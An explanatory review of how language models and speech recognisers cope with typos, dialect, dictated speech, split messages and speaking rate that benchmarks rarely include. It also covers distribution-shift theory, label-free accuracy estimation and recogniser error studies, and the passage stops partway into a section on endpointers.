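# How AI models handle phrasing, pacing and style that benchmarks leave out

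## What benchmarks sample and what people actually type and say

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and in some versions sound or pictures, and produces a reply. Developers and buyers compare these models mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs with a scoring rule. A model's score is usually the share of inputs it gets right. The inputs tend to be complete, correctly spelt questions, each in a single message. Users, however, mistype, write in dialect, leave things out, think aloud, stop in mid-sentence and dictate into their phones. Researchers in several areas now try to measure how much accuracy models lose on such inputs, and whether models that only read text fail in the same ways as speech systems.

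In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) review 445 language-model benchmarks. They describe GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, as a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning in which models answer word problems and are scored on whether the final answer matches exactly. They add that the items in any benchmark are a sample from a much larger set of questions its makers could have asked. About 39% of the benchmarks in the review took at least some items from whatever dataset was readily available, and only 17% drew any at random from a defined range of tasks.

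The sample matters because a score is an average. Sort the test inputs by style and the score becomes

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

where each w is the share of test inputs in one style and each a is the model's accuracy on that style. A style with a share of zero drops out of the sum. Accuracy on it could be 90% or 10% and the score would be the same.

A benchmark with only a small share of casual questions is nearly as bad as one with none. If 95% of its questions are formal, a hypothetical model that correctly answers 60% of formal questions and 20% of casual ones would score 58%. Among users who write casually 90% of the time, the same model would succeed only 24% of the time. A second hypothetical model that answers 55% of formal questions and 50% of casual ones would score lower on the benchmark (about 55%) but succeed about twice as often for those users (about 51%). Researchers use the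 term distribution shift for this kind of difference between the inputs used to train or test a model and the inputs it later receives.

### One question in four forms

In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) made a long series of alterations to one GSM8K question about a boy's use of writing paper. The table adapts their question, changing a month to "4 weeks" so that the answer is exactly 240. Its last row follows *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, in which Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete questions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message.

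| Form | What reaches the model |
|---|---|
| Clean | Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week. Each pad has 30 sheets. How many sheets does he use in 4 weeks? |
| Typed with errors | Miguel uses 2 pads of paoer aweek. Each pad has 30 sehets. How many sheets does he use in 4 weeks? |
| Dictated casually | um, so, like, Miguel goes through two pads of paper a week, you know, and there are thirty sheets in a pad, so how many sheets is he, uh, how many does he use in four weeks |
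| Split over messages | First "How much paper does Miguel use?", then "I mean sheets, over 4 weeks", then "He uses 2 pads a week", and last "There are 30 sheets in a pad" |

The second row contains three perturbations, which are deliberate edits to a test input. They imitate hitting a neighbouring key, missing a space and swapping two letters. The edits leave the numbers unchanged, so the correct answer stays the same. Hu and colleagues also protect numbers when they add typing errors.

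The dictated form has disfluencies (fillers, repetitions, false starts and self-corrections) and a different register, a way of using language suited to a setting. "Um" is a filler, and "how many sheets is he, uh, how many does he use" contains a false start. Removing every "um" and "like" would still leave one long chain of clauses, as talk among friends often is. A prepared speech is also spoken, but its register is closer to writing. Hu and colleagues therefore test casual and prepared speech separately, with fillers at about 5% in the casual version and 1.5% in the prepared one. Their casual versions are about 66% longer than the written originals.

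The split form has correct spelling and simple grammar, but its pacing is different. After the first message, the model has no numbers and can ask for them, wait, or guess. By the last message, it has all the information in the clean form.

### From the keyboard or the microphone to the model

When someone types to a language model, a program splits the string of characters into tokens, the words and pieces of words in which the model reads text. A typo changes the characters and often the tokens too. For example, "paper" is common enough to have its own token, while "paoer" will probably be split into fragments. The string preserves the writer's phrasing and style but almost none of their pacing. A writer can pause for a minute between two words and produce the same string, so the only pacing that remains is their choice of when to press "send".

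Speech can reach a language model through a cascade, in which a speech recogniser turns the recording into text and passes the transcript to the model. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes this arrangement as a chain of three stages: speech to text, the model's work on the text, and text back to speech. Before the chain, an endpointer detects when the speaker has finished, and a long pause in the middle of a sentence can trigger it too early. The transcript does not record the pause. An accent affects the recogniser, but its effects reach the language model only as wrong words. Register and fillers arrive more or less as the person spoke them.

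A recogniser's mistakes are usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose Miguel's friend says "and there are thirty sheets in a pad", and the transcript reads "and so there are thirteen sheets in pad". The recogniser inserted "so", substituted "thirteen" for "thirty" and deleted "a". Three errors over eight spoken words give a rate of 37.5%.

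The measure counts every word equally, which limits how well it can predict the performance of a language model that reads the transcript. If the transcript's only error is "thirteen", the error rate is 12.5%, and a language model that reasons perfectly from it will answer 104 instead of 240. If the only error is a missing "a", the rate is the same but the error does no harm.

Dictation uses the front half of a cascade. The person speaks, and the model receives the transcript as if it had been typed. Coding agents (programs that change software on request) such as Claude Code and Codex accept dictated instructions. Some dictation tools, including Typeless, use a second language model to tidy the transcript before sending it, and the speaker may never look at the result. Hu and colleagues treat this rewriting separately from the register of the speech, because the tool's developer chose the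 rewriting, whereas the speaker chose the register.

An audio-native model takes in sound directly, without a separate transcript, so hesitation, accent, speed and tone of voice can all affect the answer, for better or worse. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, note that such systems respond faster and preserve cues in the voice that a transcript loses. However, developers have no intermediate text to inspect or correct before the model acts. The two designs are no longer clearly distinct. OpenAI also offers GPT-Live, in which one model listens and talks at the same time while a separate model, which can be an ordinary text model, does the reasoning.

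### Ordinary variation, attacks and harder questions

Typing errors are common even among people who write prompts for a living. *PromptSet* (2024), a collection of prompts from programmers' code, estimates that about one prompt in eight contains a typo. The figure is rough because it relies on a spelling checker, which flagged nearly 17,000 words after some filtering, and a hand check of 200 suggested that only 33% to 40% of the flagged words were real mistakes. These typos come from ordinary use rather than from an attempt to make a model fail.

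An attacker chooses which typing errors to use. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) tries many errors and, in each round, keeps the ones that push a model furthest towards declining to answer. Each error alone looks like something a hurried person might type, but because the errors are selected, the failure rate measures how badly a model can do when someone searches for its weak spots. This section is concerned with users who hit wrong keys at random, and the failure rate under attack is a poor estimate of what happens to them.

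Ordinary variation is also different from difficulty. If Miguel used one more pad each week than the week before, the answer would be 420 sheets and the problem would take more steps. A model that failed this version might be weak at arithmetic but handle casual English well. A fair test of phrasing therefore needs meaning-preserving edits, which change neither the correct answer nor the information needed to reach it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies this criterion to its own edits.

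Language models don't always meet that condition when they rewrite questions. Hu and colleagues had a judge model check whether each rewritten question kept its original meaning. It passed 89% of the casual spoken versions, but only 73% of the versions in which a model had condensed the speech into concise prose.

Real requests also often lack information that a benchmark question would supply. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model labelled more than 75% of 500 real ChatGPT queries as too vague to answer concretely without guessing what the user wanted. Missing information must account for some of the accuracy that models lose on real prompts, and better handling of typos or slang would not recover that part.

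### What the test sets contain

The most direct comparison of style comes from programming. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compares 718 opening requests that developers sent to coding agents with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks whose tasks come from issue reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. A language model labelled the style and content of each text. It classed 87% of the real requests as casual and 94% of the benchmark problems as formal, including every problem in SWE-bench Pro. About half of the real requests used commands ("fix it"), while about 89% of the benchmark problems were written as statements.

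The same audit found an equally large gap in content. Of the real requests, 88% gave only the problem itself, at most with minor extras such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. When Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark problems to match real requests in both style and content, the solve rate of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Changing the style alone had small effects that varied from model to model. In coding, then, a benchmark can be almost entirely formal without distorting results much, and the information missing from real requests seems to lower scores more.

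Outside programming, the evidence is thinner and rests more on researchers' descriptions than on counts. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) describes prominent benchmarks as highly formal, closer to standardised tests or technical documentation than to conversation. The review by Bean and colleagues suggests where the formality comes from, although it did not measure style. About 43% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks, 38% drew on human exams and other existing sources, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Exams don't need to repeat a question in several phrasings, so a benchmark built from them has only one phrasing of each.

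*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports that story-writing benchmarks use short, fixed prompts such as film synopses, while real users revise a prompt and try again. When the study could match a prompt to an earlier version, that version was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time, so even a test that covered whole conversations would miss most of the revisions.

In speech benchmarks, the counterpart to formal prose is the sentence read aloud. Tay and colleagues found that seven speech recognisers had an average word error rate of 4.1% on English sentences read from a script and 19.9% on English conversation. The recordings also differ in other ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to register alone.

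Some companies now build tests from their own users' requests. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain (2026) explains that the makers of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, take tasks from their engineers' real sessions and keep the descriptions deliberately short, unlike the detailed GitHub issues in public benchmarks. Such a test is closer to actual use, at least by Cursor's own engineers. It is less useful for measuring the effect of wording because, as Kim and colleagues point out, wording in real sessions varies with the task, the codebase and the difficulty.

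### What each kind of study isolates

All the research involves that trade-off between realism and control. Experiments that edit benchmark questions favor control. They keep the problem and the correct answer and change only the wording, so a lower score comes either from the edit or from chance. Chance is not negligible. When Hu and colleagues scored identical clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Other experiments make the same comparison after rewriting the question in a different style, but the rewriter is usually a language model, and its own writing habits affect the result.

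Putting the same question through a typed and a spoken route isolates the effect of the route. Hu and colleagues make this comparison using text that imitates speech, so it leaves out speech-recognition errors. They considered using a synthetic voice to introduce these errors but decided against it, partly because synthetic speech is so clear that a recogniser transcribes it almost perfectly.

Recordings of human speakers do contain such errors. Tay and colleagues start from real recordings and add echo, telephone compression or bursts of noise, one at a time, so the sound gets worse while the speaker and words stay the same. Simulated callers make it possible to test timing, because a scripted or model-driven caller can pause or interrupt at the same point on every run. Tests in text can control pacing in a similar way. Laban and Hayashi also give models all the pieces of a split question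 at once, as a list in one message. A model that answers the list correctly but fails in the conversation can handle the rewording but struggles when the information arrives bit by bit.

Logs of real prompts show what people send and in what proportions, but they are weak evidence about causes, for the reason Kim and colleagues give. Trials of remedies reverse the usual experiment by keeping the awkward inputs fixed and changing the system, for example through further training or a step that cleans the text first. All of these designs need at least some examples of the style in question. Where nobody has collected any, researchers can only use theory to work out how far accuracy on tested styles can constrain accuracy on an untested one, and under what assumptions.

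## Theory: what can be inferred about inputs nobody tested

A benchmark supplies questions with known answers from one distribution, P. Users send questions from another distribution, Q, and nobody attaches the correct answers. What a developer wants to know is the expected error under Q:

error under Q = Σ q(x) e(x)

A model's error rate in use is the sum of q(x)e(x) over all inputs x, where q(x) is the probability that a user sends x and e(x) is the probability that the model gets it wrong. The benchmark gives the same sum with q(x) replaced by p(x), the probability of x in the test set. The theory of distribution shift is largely about how to infer the first sum from the second, and what assumptions that requires.

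### Reweighting the scores a benchmark already has

Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average over benchmark questions:

error under Q = Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] e(x)

Each question now counts in proportion to q(x)/p(x). Statisticians call this importance weighting. If a kind of question is ten times as common among users as in the benchmark, each example of it counts ten times.

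Suppose a benchmark has 950 standard questions and 50 casual ones, and a model answers 90% of the standard questions and 78% of the casual ones correctly. Its score is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 78% = 89.4%. If half of users' questions are casual, we can estimate the model's accuracy on users' questions by weighting each casual question by 0.50/0.05 = 10 and each standard one by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. The reweighted accuracy is 84%, and calculating it requires no new questions or grading.

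The new estimate is less precise because half of it rests on 50 casual questions. Its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) rises from about 1 percentage point to about 3. A warning sign is a high average squared weight, which is 1 when the two mixes match and 5.3 in this example.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) sets out the two conditions that the method needs. Every kind of input that users send must have some chance of appearing in the benchmark, and the relation between inputs and correct answers must be the same in the benchmark as in actual use. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the second condition as a common assumption of methods that estimate performance.

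When the weights depend only on style, the second condition is harder to meet, because the benchmark's casual questions must be as hard as the users' casual ones. Often they won't be. In the coding requests that Kim and colleagues examined, casual wording and missing detail occurred together, so a few casual but complete benchmark questions would be poor substitutes for users' requests, and a weight of 10 would magnify the mismatch.

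### When the benchmark has no casual questions at all

If no benchmark question is casual, the weight is 0.50/0, which is undefined. This is true of SWE-bench Pro, where Kim and colleagues found only formal problems.

If a model answers 90% of formal questions correctly and half its users write casually, its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × a, where a is its unknown accuracy on casual questions. Since a can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, overall accuracy must lie between 45% and 95%. If 90% of users write casually, the range is 9% to 99%. The width of the range always equals the share of untested inputs, so testing additional formal questions does not narrow it.

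Describing the questions more coarsely can make all the weights finite. For example, if we group the questions by topic instead of style, both collections might contain algebra and geometry. Language requires some grouping of this kind, because almost no exact sentence appears twice. But weights based on topic correct only for differences in topic, not style.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) shows what happens when the description leaves something out. It uses GPT-4.1's results on MATH, a set of competition problems, to estimate the model's performance on two edited versions, one that changes surface details such as the numbers and one that changes the logic of the problem. It computes the weights from numerical summaries of the text and combines them with a second model that predicts the errors.

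The resulting estimates were too optimistic for both versions, though less so for the surface edits. For the logic edits, most of the text summaries gave an average squared weight close to 1, as if the two collections were the same. An estimate can therefore miss a shift and show no sign of having done so. (Neither set of edits imitates casual writing, so the size of the error there is anyone's guess.)

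Lin and colleagues add an allowance for whatever the summary leaves out:

worst-case error = adjusted estimate + ρ C_Y C_D σ ν

The last two factors, σ and ν, come from the data. σ measures how badly the second model predicts the errors, and ν is the square root of the average squared weight. The other three are unknown. C_Y and C_D measure how much the missing information would improve the predicted errors and the weights, and ρ measures how closely those two improvements are correlated. Anyone applying the formula has to choose plausible values for these three, for instance by hiding a known feature and measuring how much worse the estimate gets. The formula also requires every kind of user input to have some chance of appearing in the benchmark, so it doesn't help with a style whose share of the benchmark is exactly zero.

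### A bound based on distance

A different approach dispenses with weights and asks how far apart the two collections are. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result for classifiers that choose between two answers. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, it is

error under Q ≤ error under P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The first term on the right is the ordinary benchmark error. The second involves a divergence, d, defined relative to some class of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the class disagree at some rate on P and at some rate on Q, and d is twice the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error under P and error under Q that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

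The proof compares the model with the best joint classifier, h\*. The model's error under Q is at most the error of h\* under Q plus the rate at which the two disagree under Q. That disagreement rate exceeds the rate under P by at most ½ d. The disagreement rate under P is at most the model's error under P plus the error of h\* under P. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

For meaning-preserving edits, λ should be small, provided the class includes a classifier that does well on both styles. Computing λ still requires correct answers from Q. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that reducing the divergence may not be enough when no classifier in the class does well on both collections.

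The divergence causes more trouble in practice. Researchers usually approximate it by training a classifier to tell the two collections apart and computing 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate (*Beyond H-Divergence*, 2020). The result ranges from 0, when the classifier does no better than guessing, to 2, when it separates the collections perfectly. A simple classifier could probably separate dictated questions full of "um" and "like" from textbook questions with 5% error, which gives a divergence of 1.8. If the benchmark error is 10%, the bound on the error for dictated questions is then 10% + 90% (half the divergence) + λ. This is at least 100%, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

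The sampling term is also large. Ben-David and colleagues give it as

4 √[(2v log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m]

where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each collection, δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is. A linear classifier with nine features has v = 10. With 10,000 examples from each side and a 5% risk, the term alone adds about 57 percentage points. Neural networks are far more flexible than that.

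The bound must hold for the most damaging difference that could exist between the two collections, so it can overstate the harm from a milder one. For example, adding "um" to the start of every question in one collection makes the two perfectly separable but may do no harm.

### How to measure the distance between two collections of text

Distances between two sets of prompts are still useful for monitoring, because they take little compute and can signal that users have started to write differently. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared several such distances in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using 1,000 prompts from each set.

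*MAUVE* (2021) introduced a score, also called MAUVE, for comparing a collection of machine-written text with a collection of human text. The method converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near each other. It divides the space of embeddings into regions and compares how much of each collection falls into each region. A score near 1 means the collections overlap almost completely, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. Random halves of the same pool of prompts scored 0.96 on average, so other scores should be compared with 0.96 rather than 1.

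Depth-based scores also use embeddings, but they measure how central a text is to a collection. In Seegmiller and Preum's version, the score is roughly the chance that a new prompt is at least as central to the old collection as an old prompt. The score is 0.50 when there is no shift, and lower values mean more shift.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned a model on the old prompts and computed its perplexity on the new ones. This measure stayed closer to the random baseline than the others, perhaps because the model's original training included so much varied text that it could predict most text well. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that texts share. Typos and slang should affect it directly, but a change of topic also does.

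None of these distances is measured in units of accuracy. On real prompts, larger shifts over time did tend to accompany worse performance, but a drop in MAUVE from 0.96 to 0.60 can't be converted into lost percentage points without examples of earlier shifts and the losses that went with them. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) tries to learn the conversion by training a predictor on descriptions of many past shifts across many models, on the assumption that the next shift will resemble them. Garg and colleagues tested a simpler predictor of this sort on images. Fitting it to known shifts cut its average error on unfamiliar kinds of object from 24 to 13 percentage points, which is still a poor basis for a decision.

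### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Users' questions are plentiful but their correct answers are scarce, so several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from the questions and the model's outputs alone. Garg and colleagues proved that no such method can work in general. Two worlds could have the same benchmark and the same unanswered user questions, but different correct answers to those questions. An estimator would receive identical data in both worlds and have to return the same number, although the model's accuracy differs. This argument applies even to arithmetic, where the question determines the answer, because these methods are meant for cases where the estimator can't work out every answer itself.

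Even a choice between two reasonable assumptions can matter. Suppose a company sorts customers' messages into complaints and enquiries, and the share of casual messages rises. Customers may have become more casual in general, or there may be more complaints, which tend to be casual. These explanations require different weights and generally give different estimates of the error rate, but the unlabelled messages may fit both equally well.

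Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, uses a model's confidence in its answers to estimate its accuracy on users' questions. If the model gets 10% of the benchmark wrong, they choose the threshold that 10% of its benchmark confidence scores fall below. They then apply the same threshold to the users' questions. If 22% of the scores fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The estimate is accurate only if the share of answers below the threshold still matches the share of wrong answers.

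The estimates were within about 5 percentage points of the true accuracy for most shifts in images. In two tests with DistilBERT, a small language model, the average error was about 1.6 points on product reviews and about 7 on online comments. For images, the average error rose to roughly 7 to 20 points when the new ones showed subtypes missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal within a familiar category. An untested style of writing may be more like those missing subtypes than like a blurred photograph, although a large language model's training data probably included casual writing.

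Evidence about newer language models' confidence is mixed. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that GPT-4o's average confidence on unlabelled examples was strongly correlated with its performance across tasks, but the signals from smaller models were weaker. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 30 models' stated confidence with the confidence implied by their internal signals. The two matched only weakly on individual answers, and models trained to follow instructions were often overconfident. The results are compatible, since errors on single answers can cancel out in an average. When only a model's stated confidence is available, it is still worth checking it against some known answers before setting a threshold.

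Agreement between two models can be measured without knowing the correct answers. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted how often pairs of neural networks, drawn from a large set, agreed on familiar data against how often they agreed on shifted data. The points often fell close to a straight line. When they did, the line relating the networks' accuracy on the two datasets had nearly the same slope and intercept.

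We can therefore estimate accuracy on the new data by fitting the line to the agreement rates and using it to convert benchmark accuracy. Baek and colleagues first apply the probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For example, with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.25, a benchmark accuracy of 90% becomes 1.28 on the transformed scale. The line maps this to 0.78, which converts back to an accuracy of about 78%.

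The crucial assumption is that the two lines match. Anyone can partly check this by seeing whether the agreement points lie on a line. Where they did, the average error was at most 2 percentage points. On images of tissue from different hospitals, both the agreement points and the accuracy points were widely scattered. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) also found matching lines for language models in question answering, even when the models came from different base models. However, those models had received further training on the task, whereas most people use a chatbot without training it on theirs.

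Agreement among models is much less reliable as direct evidence that an answer is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

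A model can also give the same answer consistently and be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 samples per question in each run. Agreement among the samples correlated with correctness, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59 (1 is a perfect match in order). When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a graduate-level science question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The figure may differ for current models, which are well ahead of GPT-4.1, but the study of correlated errors gives little reason to expect better models to make more independent mistakes.

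The straight-line method can still work when models share errors, because it uses their agreement on both datasets and does not equate agreement with accuracy. It fails if the new phrasing makes models wrong in the same way. For example, if a transcript has "thirteen" for "thirty", as in the question about Miguel's paper, every competent model will give the same wrong answer, so agreement will be perfect even though accuracy is zero.

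Li, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) that performance estimates based only on the tested model's outputs get worse when the inputs shift, because the shift amplifies that model's biases. They add a second, broadly trained model and combine the two models' predictions into a reference. This improved their estimates on a range of datasets, but the reference still has to be right where the tested model is wrong.

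In *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025) estimate a speech recogniser's word error rate without a human transcript. They run a second, strong recogniser on the same recording and count the differences between the two transcripts. They also measure how well the first transcript matches the sound, using embeddings that cover both speech and text. A regression model, trained on other datasets that have human transcripts, estimates the error rate from these two measurements. This method requires the relationship between disagreement and error to be the same in the new recordings as in the training data.

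The table shows actual word error rates followed by the estimates, in per cent, for three of the more than 40 recognisers they tested.

| Recordings | Canary-1b | Parakeet-tdt-1.1b | Whisper-large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy audiobooks | 4.1 / 6.4 | 3.4 / 6.0 | 4.6 / 5.9 |
| Medical consultations | 16.2 / 13.4 | 13.5 / 13.2 | 18.7 / 12.0 |
| Air traffic control | 30.4 / 35.5 | 28.3 / 35.7 | 64.7 / 73.9 |
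| Accented parliamentary speeches | 23.2 / 12.1 | 17.9 / 10.2 | 19.2 / 18.1 |

Many of these estimates would be good enough to notice a serious problem, but on the accented speeches Canary's true error rate is almost twice the estimate. The gap is 11.1 points, although the paper's discussion gives it as 1.1. A buyer relying on the estimates would also choose Canary over Whisper for accented speakers, even though Canary makes more errors. Shared mistakes are a plausible cause, because Canary and Parakeet are both Nvidia models and the second recogniser is whichever other model ranks highest overall.

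The estimate's accuracy depends mostly on the second recogniser. Without it, the average error in the estimated number of wrong words rose from about 1 to more than 3 per recording. A recogniser's own confidence can't easily replace it, because that confidence is often poorly calibrated and too high, according to *Read What You Hear* (2026). Estimates for speech recognisers and text models therefore share the weakness of looking best where all the available systems fail together.

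Grading a small random sample of answers often measures accuracy better than a cleverer estimator does. If the true accuracy on casual questions is 78%, grading 100 randomly chosen ones gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, and grading 400 gives about 4. That compares well with errors of 7 to 20 points on unfamiliar subtypes, and grading requires no assumption about confidence or agreement. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines a few graded examples with many ungraded ones.

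### Testing many phrasings of the same question

When developers can write or generate alternative phrasings, they can move from guessing about Q to sampling part of it. The obstacle is cost, since 100 phrasings of a benchmark take 100 times as many model calls. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce it with PromptEval, a method adapted from educational testing. It runs a small, balanced selection of the possible pairs of phrasing and question, then fits a model of the form

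probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ − β)])

where θ describes how helpful the phrasing is and β how hard the question is. Each phrasing's overall score combines the answers actually observed with predictions for the pairs that nobody ran.

The formula assumes that if a worse phrasing lowers the chance of success from 90% to 78% on one question, it must lower it from 50% to 28% on a harder one. A typo that hurts performance only on questions with unusual names doesn't fit this pattern. PromptEval can still estimate the overall effect of such typos, but it may be wrong about which questions the model will fail.

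On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the distribution of scores over 100 phrasings with only as many model calls as two to four ordinary runs. Within one subject, 200 calls were enough to estimate the median accurately, under 1% of the calls that a full test would take. Estimating the extremes took more calls. They suggest using the 5th percentile, the score that only the worst 5% of phrasings fall below, as a guide to the score that people unfamiliar with prompt-writing would get.

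Without such a model, the number of phrasings needed depends on which summary of the scores one wants to estimate. For most of the models, the best and worst of the 100 phrasings differed by around 10 percentage points within a subject. If the scores follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the average over 4 phrasings has a standard error of about 1 point, and the average over 16 has about half a point. These figures ignore chance variation from the questions and from repeated runs, which needs a separate analysis. Some tasks vary far more. Maia Polo and colleagues cite earlier work that found differences of up to 76 points between formats, and a handful of phrasings would not give a useful estimate there.

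Estimating performance on the worst phrasings takes a much larger sample. With 20 randomly chosen phrasings, the chance of including at least one from the worst 5% is 64%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 phrasings, and a single example is still an unreliable estimate of how poorly the model performs on that group. Developers also can't rely on reusing one model's worst phrasing to test another, because Maia Polo and colleagues found little consistency between models in which phrasings worked best.

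"Worst-phrasing score" can mean two things. One is the average score of the least successful phrasing. The other, stricter score counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every phrasing, and it can be much lower. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time whatever the wording, with independent errors. Each of ten phrasings has an expected score of 95%, but the model answers all ten versions of a question correctly only about 60% of the time, even though wording has no effect. The strict score therefore needs to be compared with the same score for ten repeats of one phrasing, and scores based on different numbers of phrasings are not comparable.

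These figures all also depend on the pool of phrasings. For MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues varied template features such as colons and dashes, so the 5th percentile of that pool describes users who format their prompts badly. It is a poor guide to how a model handles someone who dictates a question with two false starts and a number corrected halfway through, unless somebody has first collected examples of such speech.

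## Recordings of human speakers: where speech recognisers fail

Researchers have collected recordings of hesitant, hurried and accented speech for decades, and these preserve the speaker's pacing. They usually run a recogniser on the recordings and compute its word error rate.

### Fast and slow speech

Zeng, Yin and Wang (2015), in *Learning Speech Rate in Speech Recognition*, trained recognisers on speech of one speed and tested them on speech of another. They took 95 hours of spontaneous Chinese speech from online applications and measured the speed of each recording in phones (individual speech sounds) per second. They then made three training sets of equal size from the recordings: the slower half, the faster half and a random half. The table gives the word error rates of their neural-network recognisers, in per cent.

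| Training speech | Slow test speech | Fast test speech |
|---|---|---|
| Slower half | 35.4 | 36.5 |
| Faster half | 40.4 | 28.1 |
| Random half | 36.2 | 29.2 |

Training on the wrong speed made results 5 percentage points worse on slow speech and about 8 points worse on fast speech. Training on the random half came within about a point of the best result on both, so a training set with mixed speeds avoided nearly all of this loss.

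Very slow speech remained difficult even with all 95 hours of training data. The error rate was 45.7% below 4 phones per second, compared with 28.0% at ordinary speeds (4 to 10 phones per second) and 31.2% at faster speeds. One possible reason is scarce data, since most of the training recordings were at ordinary speeds.

Speaking rate also changes how long each sound lasts. Recognisers of that period treated a speech sound as a state that ends with probability p at each short time step, which makes its expected length 1/p steps. If p is 0.1, the expected length is 10 steps. Someone who talks twice as fast finishes the sound in 5, so p should be 0.2. When Zeng and colleagues adjusted these probabilities to suit the speaker's speed, the error rate on fast speech fell from 31.2% to 30.1%, but the rate on slow speech did not change.

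The researchers argue that speed also changes the sounds themselves, because the mouth moves differently. To test this, they gave the neural network the speaking rate as an extra input. The error rate fell to 29.5% on fast speech and 44.9% on slow speech. This supports the idea, but it closed less than 1 point of the 18-point gap between slow and ordinary speech, so most of the difficulty with slow speech must come from something else.

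Hesitation may be one cause of recognition errors. Researchers often compute speaking rate as the number of words divided by the length of the recording, so a person who talks quickly but pauses a lot counts as slow. Rai, Jaiswal and Mukherjee (2023), in *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates*, used this measure on 9,860 English-language lectures from Indian universities. YouTube's automatic captions had a median error rate of 15.3% for the slowest third of lectures and 13.9% for the fastest third, and inserted words made up the largest part of the difference. The most experienced lecturers also had high error rates. Their videos contained fillers, repeated words and the noise of writing on a blackboard, and stopping to write also lowers the number of words a lecturer speaks per minute.

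Fast speech can also cause errors because people shorten or drop sounds ("did you eat" can shrink to "jeet"), which leaves the recogniser with less to work from. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recognisers on 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversation in 15 Indian languages and found that errors rose at both ends of the speed range. One recogniser, Indic Conformer, had an error rate of 27.57% on slow speech, 24.75% at moderate speed and 27.53% on very fast speech.

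*Factors affecting ASR performance* (Basu, K J and colleagues, 2026) found that whether faster speech raises or lowers errors depends on the language. In Hindi, errors fell as people spoke faster, and the study suggests that hesitation or noise may explain the errors in slow speech. In Bengali, Kannada, Telugu and Marathi, errors rose at high speeds. These results may not conflict with the U-shaped pattern in Voice of India, whose figures average over languages, because errors that fall with speed in one language and rise in others can produce a U when averaged.

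Speaking speed also mattered less in Voice of India than sound quality and clip length. The U-shaped curve of error rate against speed is less than 3 percentage points deep. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate rose from 13.4% in the quarter of recordings with the best sound quality to 23.4% in the quarter with the worst. Amazon's recogniser had an error rate of 10.5% on clips longer than 5 seconds and 18.7% on clips shorter than 2 seconds.

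### When a pause ends the turn

A recogniser can transcribe only what the system records. In a voice assistant, the endpointer continuously estimates how likely it is that the speaker has finished, using cues such as the length of the silence and whether the last word would make a natural ending. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the assistant stops recording. A low threshold gives quick replies but cuts off people who pause.

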